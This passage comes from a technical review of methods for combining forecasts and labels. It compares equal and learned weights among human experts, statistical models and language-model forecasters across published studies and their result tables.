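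Other models are designed to estimate the dependence directly. Snorkel, a popular system for combining labels, can extend the Dawid–Skene model with correlations between pairs of sources. *Evaluating multiple models using labeled and unlabeled data* (2025) tried a standard method for finding such pairs in a set of classifiers. The method marked every classifier as dependent on every other, and fitting the model became unreliable. Without the correlations, the model was equivalent to Dawid–Skene.

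### Comparisons with majority vote

Dawid–Skene works well when its assumptions hold. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated independent votes from annotators of differing accuracy, some of them adversarial. Dawid–Skene recovered the right label 6 to 7 percentage points more often than majority vote, and 3.0 to 3.5 points more often when there were no adversarial annotators.

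A simpler rule, which weighted annotators by their agreement with the consensus, hardly improved on majority vote. With three votes per item, the two methods gave identical results. Each annotator's vote was a third of the consensus it was compared with, and that consensus was wrong on a fifth of the items.

In weak supervision, engineers label training data with many unreliable rules, such as "a message containing this phrase is spam", and combine the rules' votes. *WRENCH* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) compared methods that combine these votes without known answers. The table gives each method's average score over 14 classification datasets. The scores mix accuracy and F1, and higher is better.

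| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Majority vote | 56.9 |
| Weighted majority vote | 53.4 |
| Dawid–Skene | 53.4 |
| Data programming | 55.5 |
| MeTaL | 58.4 |

Data programming and MeTaL are later models designed for such rules. Only MeTaL beat majority vote, by 1.5 points. Dawid–Skene did 3.5 points worse than majority vote. Overlap between rules is a likely reason, since one person often writes many rules that look for similar words. In simulations with independent rules, the methods differed most when the rules varied widely in accuracy or seldom voted.

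Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2025) found similar results in *Stronger Than You Think*, using a benchmark they built of harder text-classification tasks, including one with 77 categories. Majority vote and Dawid–Skene did best among the methods for combining votes. Two approaches to weak supervision that were more elaborate did not consistently improve on majority vote.

They also measured how many labelled examples would make the rules unnecessary. On four of six older datasets, a model trained directly on fewer than 200 labelled examples did as well as one that also used the rules. On two of the new tasks, the model needed more than 1,000 labelled examples to do as well without the rules.

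Inferred accuracies can still help when sources differ in quality. *Beyond Majority Voting* (Ai, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated language models' accuracies from their agreement and gained about one percentage point over majority vote on a multiple-choice test. With K options, the best weight for a voter with accuracy p becomes ln((K − 1)p/(1 − p)), which is zero for a voter who guesses at random.

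### Calibrating a crowd's judgments

When people give probabilities instead of votes, the same approach can learn how to interpret each person's numbers. In *Collective inference of the truth of propositions from crowd probability judgments*, Stinson, van den Bosch and colleagues (2025) asked 376 people to each judge the same 1,200 general-knowledge claims, half of them true. The table gives the approximate share of claims that each method put on the right side of 0.5 when many ratings were available.

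| Method | Known answers used | Accuracy | Calibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person at random | 0 | 62% | Overconfident |
| Majority vote | 0 | 70% | No probability given |
| Average of probabilities | 0 | 75% | Underconfident |
| Average of log odds | 0 | 77% | Underconfident |
| Average of log odds, each person recalibrated | 600 | 82% | Underconfident |
| EM model of each person's ratings | 0 | 83% | Overconfident |

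The fifth method fitted a separate curve for each person. The curve divided the person's log odds by a measure of their overconfidence and corrected any bias towards "true" or "false". This left people whose ratings were unrelated to the truth with almost no influence. Fitting one curve for the whole group did not improve accuracy, so the gain came from adjusting for differences between people.

The EM model achieved the same result without any known answers. It divides the probability scale into five ranges and estimates how often each person uses each range for true claims and for false ones. If someone rates every claim 0.9, their ratings therefore have no effect. However, the model needs many ratings from each person.

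If each person has rated only one claim, nobody can estimate how reliable each person is. For this case, Stinson and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the mean of a claim's ratings and four measures of their spread and shape. With 75 ratings per claim and 100 known answers for training, it reached about 83% accuracy, significantly better than averaging log odds. With 25 or fewer ratings per claim, it was not significantly better.

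The EM model learned which people were reliable, but its probabilities were too extreme because it adds up people's evidence as if their mistakes were independent. Adding up the raw log odds also gave probabilities that were too extreme, while averaging them gave probabilities that were not extreme enough.

Stinson and colleagues fixed this by using known answers. They fitted a two-parameter curve to between 50 and 100 claims whose truth they knew, and this made the combined probabilities well calibrated on 950 other claims. A model of how people's ratings depend on one another could in principle replace the known answers. But Stinson and colleagues point out that in a large online community, two people may have rated few or none of the same claims.

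## How have equal and performance-based weights compared among human experts and statistical models?

The best-known defence of equal weights applies them to clues rather than forecasters. In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Dawes called a formula "proper" if a method such as regression chooses its weights to give the best prediction, and "improper" if its weights are chosen any other way. Earlier research had found that proper formulas predict outcomes such as graduate students' grades better than experts' intuition does. Dawes presented evidence that improper formulas also outperform intuition, and that equal weights work well.

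*The surprising power of simple predictions* (Harford, 2026) retells an example from the article in which a formula subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they have sex. Of 30 happy couples, 28 had sex more often than they argued. Setting the weights at +1 and −1 requires no data, only knowledge of whether each clue is a good or bad sign.

Getting the sizes of the weights wrong usually reduces accuracy only slightly. Suppose two clues each have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.5, and the best weights are 2 and 1. The total using the best weights has a variance of 7, the plain sum has a variance of 3, and their covariance is 4.5. Their correlation is 4.5/√21 = 0.98, so they rank cases almost identically. Collins, in *Model complexity*, attributes much of Dawes's result to the trade-off between bias and variance. Equal weights are slightly wrong, but they don't change with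 random variation in a small sample.

This evidence is about ranking, not calibration. Turning the couples' totals into probabilities of happiness would also require knowing how often unhappy couples have a positive total and how common happy couples are.

### Physicians and football fans

Winkler and Poses (1993), in *Evaluating and Combining Physicians' Probabilities of Survival in an Intensive Care Unit*, studied estimates of patients' probability of survival from four types of physician. All four types were reasonably well calibrated and differed mainly in how well they distinguished patients who survived from those who died. Averaging more physicians' estimates improved performance on every measure, but the best combination used only the two types that did best individually. The more experienced physicians did better, so a hospital could make a similar selection by seniority without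 records of past estimates.

A related study, *Are two (inexperienced) heads better than one (experienced) head?*, covered 269 intensive-care admissions. Within a day of each admission, three physicians estimated the patient's chance of survival: an intern or resident, a fellow (a physician training in the specialty) and the attending physician in charge. The last column of the table shows the probability that a physician gave a random survivor a higher chance of survival than a random patient who died.

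| | Brier score | Correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Intern or resident | 0.126 | 0.83 |
| Fellow | 0.127 | 0.85 |
| Attending physician | 0.119 | 0.86 |
| Equal average of the two junior physicians | 0.117 | 0.85 |

The average was also slightly better calibrated than the attending physician. Averaging lowered the junior physicians' mean Brier score by about 0.0095, their average disagreement, D. It therefore removed about 0.019 of overconfidence. This would help if their individual estimates were too extreme, and the study suggests that people's estimates tend to be.

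Learned weights could hardly have improved on equal weights. The mean squared difference between the two junior physicians' estimates is 4D, or 0.038, so the best weight for the intern or resident is about 0.5 + (0.127 − 0.126)/(2 × 0.038) = 0.51.

Reeves and Pennock's *How and When to Listen to the Crowd* analysed an online contest in which skill varied far more. Players gave probabilities for American football games in 2004. Only 6 of 2,231 players beat the plain average of everyone, while 16% beat a typical group of five and 5% beat a typical group of ten. Averaging probabilities beat several ways of averaging odds, whereas log odds did better in the geopolitical tournament. Reeves and Pennock found some evidence for averaging on the odds scale if one could identify the best players in advance, which fits the sensitivity of such averages to extreme forecasts.

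### Cooke's classical model

Roger Cooke's classical model is a method for weighting experts on questions that may not have an answer for decades, such as how much melting ice sheets will raise the sea. Each expert first answers about ten test questions from the same field, to which the analyst knows the answers. For every quantity, the expert states a 5th, a 50th and a 95th percentile. As Nane and Cooke (2024), in *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, describe it, the analyst then proceeds as follows:

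1. Count how many true values fall below the 5th percentile, between the 5th and the 50th, between the 50th and the 95th, and above the 95th. A calibrated expert should have 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% there.
2. Compute 2n Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ), where n is the number of questions, sᵢ the observed shares and pᵢ the expected ones. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance (from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom).
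3. Measure informativeness, which is how concentrated the expert's distributions are compared with a flat distribution over a range that covers everyone's answers.
4. Multiply statistical accuracy by informativeness to get the weight, and give no weight to experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff.

The weights then go into a linear pool. Here are three made-up experts with ten questions each and no cutoff.

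| True values in the four ranges | Inside the 90% interval | Statistical accuracy | Informativeness | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 8 of 10 | 0.83 | 1 | 80% |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6 of 10 | 0.10 | 2 | 19.5% |
| 3, 2, 2, 3 | 4 of 10 | 0.0018 | 3 | 0.5% |

The third expert is three times as informative as the first and still gets almost no weight. *Supplementary Information for Structured Expert Judgment* (Cooke, 2022) explains that this is intended. Informativeness usually varies by less than a factor of three within a panel, while accuracy varies by several orders of magnitude, so narrow intervals can't make up for bad calibration. Analysts often choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its own best score. That typically leaves only one or two experts with any weight, which loses most of the benefit of averaging.

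Nane and Cooke object to weighting experts by Brier score because a badly calibrated forecaster can score better than a perfectly calibrated one. In their example, two forecasters each predict rain with probabilities of 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%, using each probability on 100 days. The first is perfectly calibrated. When the second gives any probability below 50%, it rains on 1% of the days, and when the second gives any probability above 50%, it rains on 99%. The second has a much better Brier score, 0.088 against 0.168 (lower is better).

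This may not be a fault in the score. Recalibration would give the second forecaster a Brier score of 0.010, and no recalibration curve could bring the first forecaster's score that low. Cooke's preference makes more sense when an analyst has only ten test questions, which are too few to fit a reliable curve for each expert, and so has to take the stated probabilities more or less at face value.

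### The dispute over validation

Nane and Cooke compared weightings across 49 studies with 526 experts and 580 test questions, between 7 and 21 per study. The table gives medians across the studies. The performance weights used here measure informativeness separately for each question, and the last column uses only the expert whose central estimates were most accurate.

| | Equal weights | Performance weights, no cutoff | Performance weights, best cutoff | Single expert |
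|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical accuracy | 0.29 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 0.02 |
| Informativeness | 0.49 | 0.94 | 1.09 | 1.85 |
| Average percentage error | 84% | 55% | 60% | 54% |

Equal weights were acceptably calibrated in most studies. Their larger drawback was vagueness, since halving informativeness roughly doubles the width of a 90% interval. The single expert had the smallest percentage error but terrible calibration, so the accuracy of central estimates is a poor guide to whose probabilities to trust.

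In a larger set of 58 studies, Cooke found that performance weights had higher statistical accuracy than equal weights in 45 and a higher product of accuracy and informativeness in 53. Results varied a lot across studies. In one study, performance weights raised statistical accuracy from 0.04 to 0.93, and in another they lowered it from 0.88 to 0.13.

For central estimates, the method of combining experts mattered more than the weights. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, used the plain average of the experts' medians as their baseline. Pooling the experts' whole distributions with equal weights and taking the pool's median improved on this by 46%, and performance weights raised the improvement to 65%. If three experts with narrow distributions have medians of 10, 12 and 1,000, the average is 341, while the median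 of the pool is near 12. Cooke (2026), in *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, finds that experts' errors include so many extreme values that averages of their point forecasts may never converge, however many are averaged.

All the figures in the table come from in-sample tests, which use the same questions to set the weights and to judge them. Nane and Cooke expect a modest loss of statistical accuracy on new questions when the analyst has optimized the cutoff, and none otherwise. But even without a cutoff, performance-based weights depend on the answers to the test questions, which gives them some advantage in these tests.

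*The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015) questions whether unequal weights are worth having, partly because they are noisy. A perfectly calibrated expert's accuracy score is roughly equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So if two such experts make independent errors, half the time one scores at least twice as high as the other, and a fifth of the time at least five times as high. Cooke accepts that ten questions can reveal only gross differences between experts, but replies that panels usually contain such differences.

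Cross-validation is one answer to the in-sample objection. Eggstaff and colleagues cross-validated 62 studies in 2014, and Resources' *Respectability Looming for Expert Judgment* presents their results as clear support for performance weights. However, the comparison uses the product of accuracy and informativeness, the same measure that gives experts more weight.

Cross-validation can also be unfair to performance weights, because it leaves fewer questions for setting them. With half as many questions and the same proportions in each range, the first expert in the made-up example would score only 16 times as high as the third, instead of 460 times. Cooke adds that there is no obvious way to choose the splits or to combine results from very different studies, and that cross-validation can't include the optimized cutoff.

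Cooke and colleagues tested whether differences between experts are more than luck. They shuffled the answers to each question among the experts in a panel, repeated this 1,000 times, and compared the real panel with the shuffled ones. If the experts were interchangeable, the best real expert's statistical accuracy would beat the median shuffled result in about half of the 49 studies. Nane and Cooke report that it did so in 36, and that the smallest percentage error in the panel was lower than its shuffled median in 38.

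Skill persists from one question to the next within a study. This is necessary for learned weights to work, but not sufficient. In Elliott's simulations, real differences in skill were often statistically detectable even though equal weights gave better forecasts.

Better weights also can't remove errors that all the experts share. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 test questions, Nane and Cooke recorded where each true value fell in each expert's distribution. The question accounted for 55% of the variation in these percentiles and the expert for under 2%. On one question, all 20 medians were too low, so every linear pool would have been too low as well. (The 2% understates how much the experts differed, because an expert who is often too high and equally often too low looks average on this measure.)

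### Weights from coherence and from contribution

Sometimes a forecaster has many estimates but no outcomes. *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (2011) used nearly half a million probability estimates from about 16,000 people about the 2008 US presidential election. Different people judged different events, and many gave incoherent answers, such as a 70% chance that a candidate wins a state and a 60% chance that they lose it. An earlier paper, *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts*, points out that plain averaging works only if every expert is coherent and answers every question.

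The method looks for the set of probabilities that obeys the laws of probability and lies as close as possible to everyone's estimates. Suppose one person gives a candidate a 0.7 chance of winning a state, and another gives a 0.5 chance of losing it. The winning probability x that minimizes

(x − 0.7)² + ((1 − x) − 0.5)²

is 0.60. If the first person counts three times as much, it is 0.65.

The study weighted people by two measures of their likely credibility. Coherence can serve as such a measure because someone whose estimates contradict one another has probably thought less carefully, and it can be checked before the election. The weighted versions were significantly more accurate than unweighted versions of the same method. But all the estimates concern a single election, and different people could be more accurate in another.

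Budescu and Chen's contribution weighting (2015) needs known outcomes. It scores people by how much they improve the crowd's average forecast rather than by their individual accuracy. With the Brier score, a person's contribution is the score of the average without them minus the score with them.

At the auction house, Dora, Emil and Fay are equally accurate, so Cooke's weights or weights based on individual Brier scores would treat them alike. But Emil contributes more to the average than Fay does, because Fay secretly copies Dora. The average of all three has a Brier score of 0.134. Without Emil it would be 0.160, so his contribution is 0.026. Without Fay it would be 0.131, so hers is −0.003.

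Dora's contribution is also −0.003, because her copy would still be there if she left. Dropping everyone with a negative contribution at once would therefore remove both women and leave Emil alone with a score of 0.160. The auction house should drop one person and recalculate before considering the next.

### Forecasting the first freeze

Weather forecasts offer a cleaner test, because the same models can produce forecasts for many past years. In *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology*, Cunen, Roksvåg and colleagues (2025) forecast the first autumn day with a mean temperature below 0°C at 103 sites in and around Norway, from 1999 to 2018. Their two sources were a seasonal forecast from September 1, with about 150 model runs, and a shorter-range forecast from September 30, with 11 runs that ended in mid-November.

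For each site and year, they fitted the combination to the other 19 years and tested it on that year. The score is the Brier score for whether the first freeze has come yet, averaged over the days of autumn. One column uses forecasts already adjusted to match each site's past temperatures, and the other uses raw forecasts.

| Method | Numbers fitted in combining | Adjusted forecasts | Raw forecasts |
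|---|---|---|---|
| Past freeze dates only | 0 | 0.0753 | 0.0753 |
| Seasonal forecast | 0 | 0.0748 | 0.0941 |
| Shorter-range forecast | 0 | 0.0854 | 0.1239 |
| Linear pool, equal weights | 0 | 0.0747 | 0.0918 |
| Linear pool, fitted weight | 1 | 0.0723 | 0.0837 |
| Beta-transformed linear pool | 3 | 0.0760 | 0.0745 |

On the adjusted forecasts, fitting one weight beat equal weights by 3%, but fitting three parameters did worse than equal weights. On the raw forecasts, the beta curve's extra parameters helped because they could correct the bias.

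Calibration followed a similar pattern. For calibrated forecasts, the percentiles at which the freezes fall have a standard deviation of about 0.29. For the adjusted forecasts, the standard deviation was 0.28 with equal weights, 0.29 with the fitted weight and 0.31 with the beta curve, whose forecasts were slightly too confident.

Part of the gain came from using different weights in different places. The scores in the table imply that the best single weighting for all sites would put about 0.75 on the seasonal forecast and score about 0.0734, worse than the 0.0723 from separate weights. The seasonal forecast should get more weight on the coast, where the first freeze often comes after the shorter-range forecast has ended, and less in the north and inland, where frost comes early.

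Cunen and colleagues also simulated two sources that each knew a different part of what determines the freeze date. They fitted the combinations to either 1,000 or 20 years. Equal weights need no training, so the table gives one score for them. (Scores from separate simulations can differ by about 0.0005 through chance.)

| Simulated sources | Equal weights | Fitted weight, 1,000 years | Fitted weight, 20 years | Beta curve, 1,000 years | Beta curve, 20 years |
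|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally informed, no bias | 0.0702 | 0.0702 | 0.0728 | 0.0697 | 0.0727 |
| Equally informed, one biased | 0.0779 | 0.0755 | 0.0765 | 0.0704 | 0.0742 |
| One much better informed, no bias | 0.0786 | 0.0766 | 0.0780 | 0.0763 | 0.0808 |
| One much better informed, the other biased | 0.0836 | 0.0776 | 0.0783 | 0.0772 | 0.0814 |

With 20 years of data, equal weights performed best only when the sources were equally good and unbiased. When one source was much better informed, the fitted weight beat equal weights but did not beat the better source alone (which scored about 0.078). The beta curve was well calibrated when trained on 1,000 years of data but overconfident when trained on 20.

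### Amount of data, spread in skill and stability

The cases differ in all three respects.

| Case | Data used to set the weights | Spread in skill | Stability of skill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two junior physicians | None | Almost none | Not tested |
| Cooke's panels | 7 to 21 test questions per study | Very large | Persists across questions in most studies |
| 2008 election | The estimates themselves | Unknown | One election only |
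| First freeze | 19 years per site | Moderate, and different by place | High |
| Home loans | About 950,000 loans | Small | High in the test used |

Differences in skill among the sources explain more than the amount of data does about when performance-based weights beat equal weights. Weights based on ten questions can improve a panel's combined estimate if some experts are so overconfident that almost any sensible weighting would remove them. Data from a hundred more patients would not have helped to weight the two junior physicians, because they were equally good.

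With enough data, fitted weights can also exploit small differences between models. In Lichtendahl and colleagues' loan data, they raised the probability of ranking a random defaulter above a random non-defaulter from 0.8205 to 0.8229, so they did more than correct the overall strength of the combined probabilities. But the test split loans from a single year at random, so it didn't show how the weights would perform under new conditions. A bank that used them for the next year's loans would be assuming that the three models' relative accuracy stayed the same.

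Cunen and colleagues think fitted weights did better for freeze dates than they usually do in economics because weather forecasts come from physical models instead of statistical models of past data. The stability of the forecasting model may matter as much. The shorter-range forecasts for all 20 years came from a single 2019 version of one model, so its errors in 19 of those years were a good guide to its error in the twentieth. In the Survey of Professional Forecasters, people join and leave and the economy changes, and averaging beat estimated weights in about half of the groups of three.

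## How have equal and learned weights compared among language models?

Language models can build a long record quickly, because anyone can put the same thousand questions to dozens of them, and this favours learned weights. But the models are trained on much of the same text, companies replace them every few months, and a past question tests a model fairly only if the answer wasn't in its training data.

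### Pairs of weaker models

Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, asked whether two weaker models together can match a stronger one. They used forecasts from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that collects probabilities for yes-or-no questions before anyone knows the answers. Some questions have several parts, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities and whether it will rain only in the first.

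They sorted 70 models into 16 overlapping groups whose members had all answered at least 1,000 of the same parts. In each group they set aside the strongest model and combined every possible pair of the others, which gave 1,121 pairs. They fitted the weights on a random half of the parts and tested them on the other half. The table gives the share of pairs that did at least as well as the strongest model or as both of their own members.

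| Rule for combining two models | Brier score matches the strongest model's | Brier score matches both members' | Calibration error matches the strongest model's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned linear pool | 28.1% | 95.7% | 68.9% |
| Learned log-odds pool | 7.5% | 91.2% | 26.0% |
| Average of probabilities | 6.2% | 65.7% | 24.2% |
| Average of log odds | 4.6% | 61.5% | 27.9% |

The learned linear pool also had a lower Brier score than the plain average for 85% of the pairs. Rules from worst-case analysis did slightly worse than the plain average. The formula that Chen and colleagues designed for an unknown prior matched the strongest model in 3.9% of pairs.

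Peng and colleagues measured calibration with the same fitted weights, which they had chosen to minimize the Brier score. The "strongest" model in each group is an easier benchmark for calibration than it looks, because it is the one with the best Brier score, and others may have been better calibrated. More than half of the learned linear pools that matched its calibration had a worse Brier score than it did.

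Adding more models to a pool hardly helped. At least one learned linear pool of two models matched the strongest model in 11 of the 16 groups, compared with 12 groups for pools of three and 11 for pools of four or five. This was despite many more chances to succeed at the larger sizes. The 17 weaker models in the largest group form 136 pairs but 6,188 sets of five. Estimation error is unlikely to be the main reason larger pools did little better, since with 500 or more training cases each extra coefficient should raise the error by only about 0.2%. The additional models probably provided mostly the same information as the first two or three.

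### Weights that also change the strength

The learned linear pool in this experiment is more flexible than an ordinary linear pool. Its coefficients can't be negative, but they don't have to sum to one:

combined probability = c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ (or 1, if the sum is larger).

The ratio of c₁ to c₂ sets the relative weights, and their sum scales the whole forecast up or down. This scaling works like a change of strength, except that it moves forecasts towards or away from 0 instead of the base rate.

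One of the most successful pairs was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Mistral Large. The linear pool gave them coefficients of 0.45 and 0.23, which total 0.68. The learned log-odds pool gave them 0.40 and 0.41. The table shows what each pool forecasts when the two models agree.

| Both models say | Plain average | Learned linear pool | Learned log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.58 |
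| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The linear pool had a Brier score of 0.152 and the log-odds pool 0.173, compared with 0.180 for Claude 3 Opus, the strongest model in the group. The linear pool lowers every forecast, which helps if the models' forecasts are generally too high. Peng and colleagues fitted the log-odds pool without an intercept, so it can only pull these forecasts towards 50%. This difference probably explains much of the gap between the two learned rules, and it has little to do with which model should get more weight.

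In the five groups with the clearest gains, the fitted coefficients of the best linear pair total between 0.66 and 0.79. In seven groups made up mostly of newer models, they total about 1, so the pool is close to an ordinary weighted average. A pair matched the strongest model in only three of those seven groups, compared with eight of the other nine.

Results by subject show the same pattern. Learned linear pools matched the strongest model for 82% of pairs on finance questions and 22% on politics. The best pairs' coefficients total 0.54 to 0.82 in finance and 0.81 to 1.00 in politics. In the best pair from one finance group, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a coefficient of 0.54 and the other model had zero, so the pooled forecasts could never exceed 0.54. The pair still scored better than the strongest model (0.201 against 0.247), entirely because the pool scaled down Claude 3.5 Sonnet's forecasts.

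Peng and colleagues repeated the main experiment with groups that shared at least 4,000 parts. The learned linear pool matched the strongest model in 67% of 97 pairs, while the plain average did so in 12%. But these groups consist mainly of older models, and the coefficients of their best pairs total only 0.66 to 0.79. The higher success rate may therefore reflect both the longer record and a greater need to correct the strength.

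### What the comparison leaves open

Peng and colleagues recalibrated each weaker model separately, with a slope and an intercept on its log odds, to check whether recalibration alone could explain the gains. The best recalibrated model matched the strongest original model in 7 of the 16 groups, but matched the best pair in only 2. Combining models therefore seems to add something beyond recalibration.

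However, the check favors pairs, because there are many more pairs than single models to pick the best from. It also omits the most informative comparison, which is with a recalibrated plain average of each pair. Recalibration would fit only the strength and keep the weights equal, so any remaining advantage of the learned pool would come from its relative weights. Without that comparison, the difference between 28.1% and 6.2% combines the effects of learning the strength and learning the relative weights.

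Peng and colleagues also used the test results to identify the strongest model and the best pairs. The strongest model probably had some luck on the test questions, which makes it harder to match. But the finding that some pair succeeded in 11 of 16 groups depends on picking the best pair after seeing the results, which a forecaster can't do. The 28.1% counts every pair, so it is a better guide to what to expect from a pair chosen blindly. The 1,121 pairs are far from independent trials, since the same models and questions appear in several groups.

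Another weakness is that the parts were split at random, so one part of a question could fall in the training half and a closely related part in the test half. A pool with two coefficients can't memorize individual answers, but it can learn how often that set of questions resolves "yes". In the analysis by subject, Peng and colleagues kept all parts of a question together, and learned pools still did well in finance. But both splits mix questions from the same period, so neither tests how the weights would perform on later questions.

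### When the average is worse than 50%

Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained on earlier questions and tested on later ones. He asked 15 models, from small ones that run on a personal computer to large commercial ones, for probabilities on questions from Manifold Markets, a prediction site where people bet play money. The models couldn't search the internet. The 160 training questions resolved before September 2025, and the 94 test questions resolved after every model's training data ended.

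The ranking column below gives the probability that a method gave a random true statement a higher number than a random false one.

| Method | Brier score | Correct ranking | On the right side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always saying 50% | 0.250 | 0.50 | – |
| Average of probabilities | 0.313 | 0.50 | 51% |
| Logistic regression | 0.241 | 0.63 | 57% |
| Neural network | 0.264 | 0.66 | 61% |

The median scored 0.343, and averaging log odds did worse. All the equal-weight methods did much worse than a forecaster who always says 50%, which would score 0.25. The average of probabilities had almost no resolution, meaning it could barely tell true statements from false ones, so nearly all of its excess over 0.25 came from miscalibration. Averaging had failed to cancel the models' overconfidence, as happens when sources make the same confident mistakes.

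Logistic regression improved on the average's Brier score by 0.072, but always saying 50% would have improved on it by 0.063, about seven eighths as much. Logistic regression came closer to the truth than the average on only 46 of the 94 questions, so its lead came from large gains on some of them. Always saying 50% would also have beaten the average on 46 questions, those where the average was on the wrong side of 50%.

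But reduced overconfidence can't explain the whole result. A recalibration curve that only rises would have left the average's ranking unchanged, so it could hardly have scored better than 0.25, and getting below that required different relative weights. With 94 questions, the ranking figure of a method with no skill has a standard error of about 0.06. Logistic regression's 0.63 is a little over two standard errors above chance, which is weak evidence of real information.

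The neural network ranked the questions slightly better than logistic regression but still scored worse than always forecasting 50%. In the Gaussian model of clues, a calibrated forecast would score about 0.230 if it ranked questions as well as the network did, and about 0.235 if it ranked them as well as logistic regression did. The network's score of 0.264 therefore suggests that it was still overconfident and needed recalibration after learning its weights.

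Fitting 15 weights and an intercept to 160 outcomes also adds error. By the rule of 1/(2T) for each fitted number, it would worsen the log score by about 0.05 without a penalty on the weights. Douven used such a penalty, which would have reduced the loss. The equal-weight average was so poor here that noisy learned weights still improved on it.

### Answers the models may have memorized

Learning how much weight to give each language model requires questions with known answers, but those answers are often already in the models' training data. This problem rarely arises with human forecasters.

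The training data of Claude Sonnet 4.6 could have included the outcomes of 156 of Douven's questions, while that of Mistral 7B, a much older model, could have included none. Where Douven could compare accuracy on questions resolved before and after a model's training data ended, models were 5 to 26 percentage points more accurate on the earlier questions. Weights fitted to results like these may favor a model for remembering outcomes, which doesn't help it predict new ones.

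The models' ranking changed a lot on the later questions. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from 2nd to 9th, while Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, rose from 14th to 6th. When Douven averaged the commercial and the small models separately, the small models' Brier score was 36% worse on his original set of 208 questions but only 9% worse on the test questions. (Some of these changes are chance, because 94 questions are too few for a reliable ranking of 15 models.)

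Douven considers this contamination a handicap for his learned methods, since they had to apply weights learned on partly memorized questions to new ones. Their success under these conditions is encouraging, but questions the models had not memorized might produce different weights. ForecastBench avoids the problem by collecting forecasts in advance, which means waiting for the outcomes.

### Accuracy and independent errors

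Douven found that the size of a model's weight in the logistic regression had a correlation of 0.48 with how independent its errors were of the other models' errors, and −0.08 with its rank for accuracy. Douven made the comparison because, if learned weights simply went to the most accurate models, a forecaster could get most of the benefit by using the best one.

This supports the view that a model is valuable for what the others lack, but the evidence is modest. With 15 models, a rank correlation of 0.48 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The penalty on the weights could also explain part of the pattern, because it splits the weight among models that give similar forecasts and leaves more for an unusual one.

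Nine of the 15 weights were negative, so the regression was using those models to correct errors they shared with the others, as the airport did when it subtracted part of model B's forecast. Douven also searched for simple formulas that imitate the neural network and found one that uses only two models. It subtracts Claude Haiku's probability from Gemini Pro's and treats the difference as log odds.

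If both models give a probability of 0.95, this formula returns 0.50. It discards whatever the two models agree on, and its forecasts always lie between 0.27 and 0.73. It scored 0.243 on the test questions, nearly as good as the logistic regression, and its narrow range prevents it from being badly overconfident. But the search used a network trained on nearly all of the original 208 questions, which include 48 of the 94 test questions, so this was only partly a test on new data.

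Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, studied the value of averaging models that make different errors when the models can use retrieved news. They used five models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4, Kimi K2.5 and a smaller open model that they had trained further on forecasting questions. For each question, they averaged five forecasts, with at most three from any one model. They tried all 101 possible ways of dividing the five forecasts among the models on 113 questions from a 2025 Metaculus tournament.

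The best allocation used two forecasts from the specially trained model, one each from Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok, and none from Kimi. The score is 0 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. Leaving out Grok and choosing the best remaining allocation lowered the score by 1.7 points, while leaving out the specially trained model lowered it by 0.6. Replacing either Gemini or GPT-5 lowered it by less than 0.1, because their forecasts were similar.

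Grok ranked only third in accuracy on its own, so its value came mainly from disagreeing with the other models. The five models here were close enough in accuracy that their ranking by value depended on how much each disagreed with the others.

The differences are small, however, since 1.7 points is about 0.012 on the ordinary log score. Aitchison and colleagues picked the best allocation on the same 113 questions they used to score it, so its lead over the other 100 includes some luck. They give no confidence intervals, and they regard the order of the models' contributions as more reliable than their sizes.

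Their winning allocation is also not far from equal weights, with 40% for one model, 20% for each of three and nothing for the fifth. They don't report the score of a plain average of all five, so the result is better evidence about which models to include than about whether to weight them unequally.

### Choosing models before seeing their forecasts

Researchers can look for redundant models without using past forecasts. In *Diverse by Reasoning*, Chetlapalli, Liao and colleagues (2026) gave 25 models 350 questions on subjects such as mathematics, science and planning. They converted each model's written reasoning into numbers that represent its content, and averaged these over the questions. They then grouped models with similar averages and chose the most typical member of each group.

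A vote among three such representatives did better than a vote among all 25 models on two sets of forecasting questions, at about a fifth of the cost. This is possibly because giving each group one vote prevents a large family of similar models from dominating. Choosing models to be as different as possible did not consistently help, which makes sense because a model can also differ from the others because it is wrong.

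This method needs no resolved forecasts, so it avoids the drawbacks of estimating weights and the problem of memorized outcomes. But Chetlapalli and colleagues tried several ways of grouping and selecting models, so a favourable result for one way is weaker evidence than if they had tested only that one. They also combined answers by voting on yes-or-no questions, so their results don't show whether a smaller group would give better calibrated probabilities.

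### Many runs of one system

A language model can give different answers when asked the same question twice, so someone with access to only one good model can still average its answers. No run has a track record that would justify giving it more weight than the others, so equal weights are the natural choice.

In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) built a system in which ten copies of a model each search the news independently and give a probability. They tested ways of combining the ten probabilities on 498 ForecastBench questions.

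| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| Mean of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| Median | 0.1138 |
| Mean without the highest and lowest | 0.1142 |
| Supervisor model chooses one of the ten | 0.1191 |
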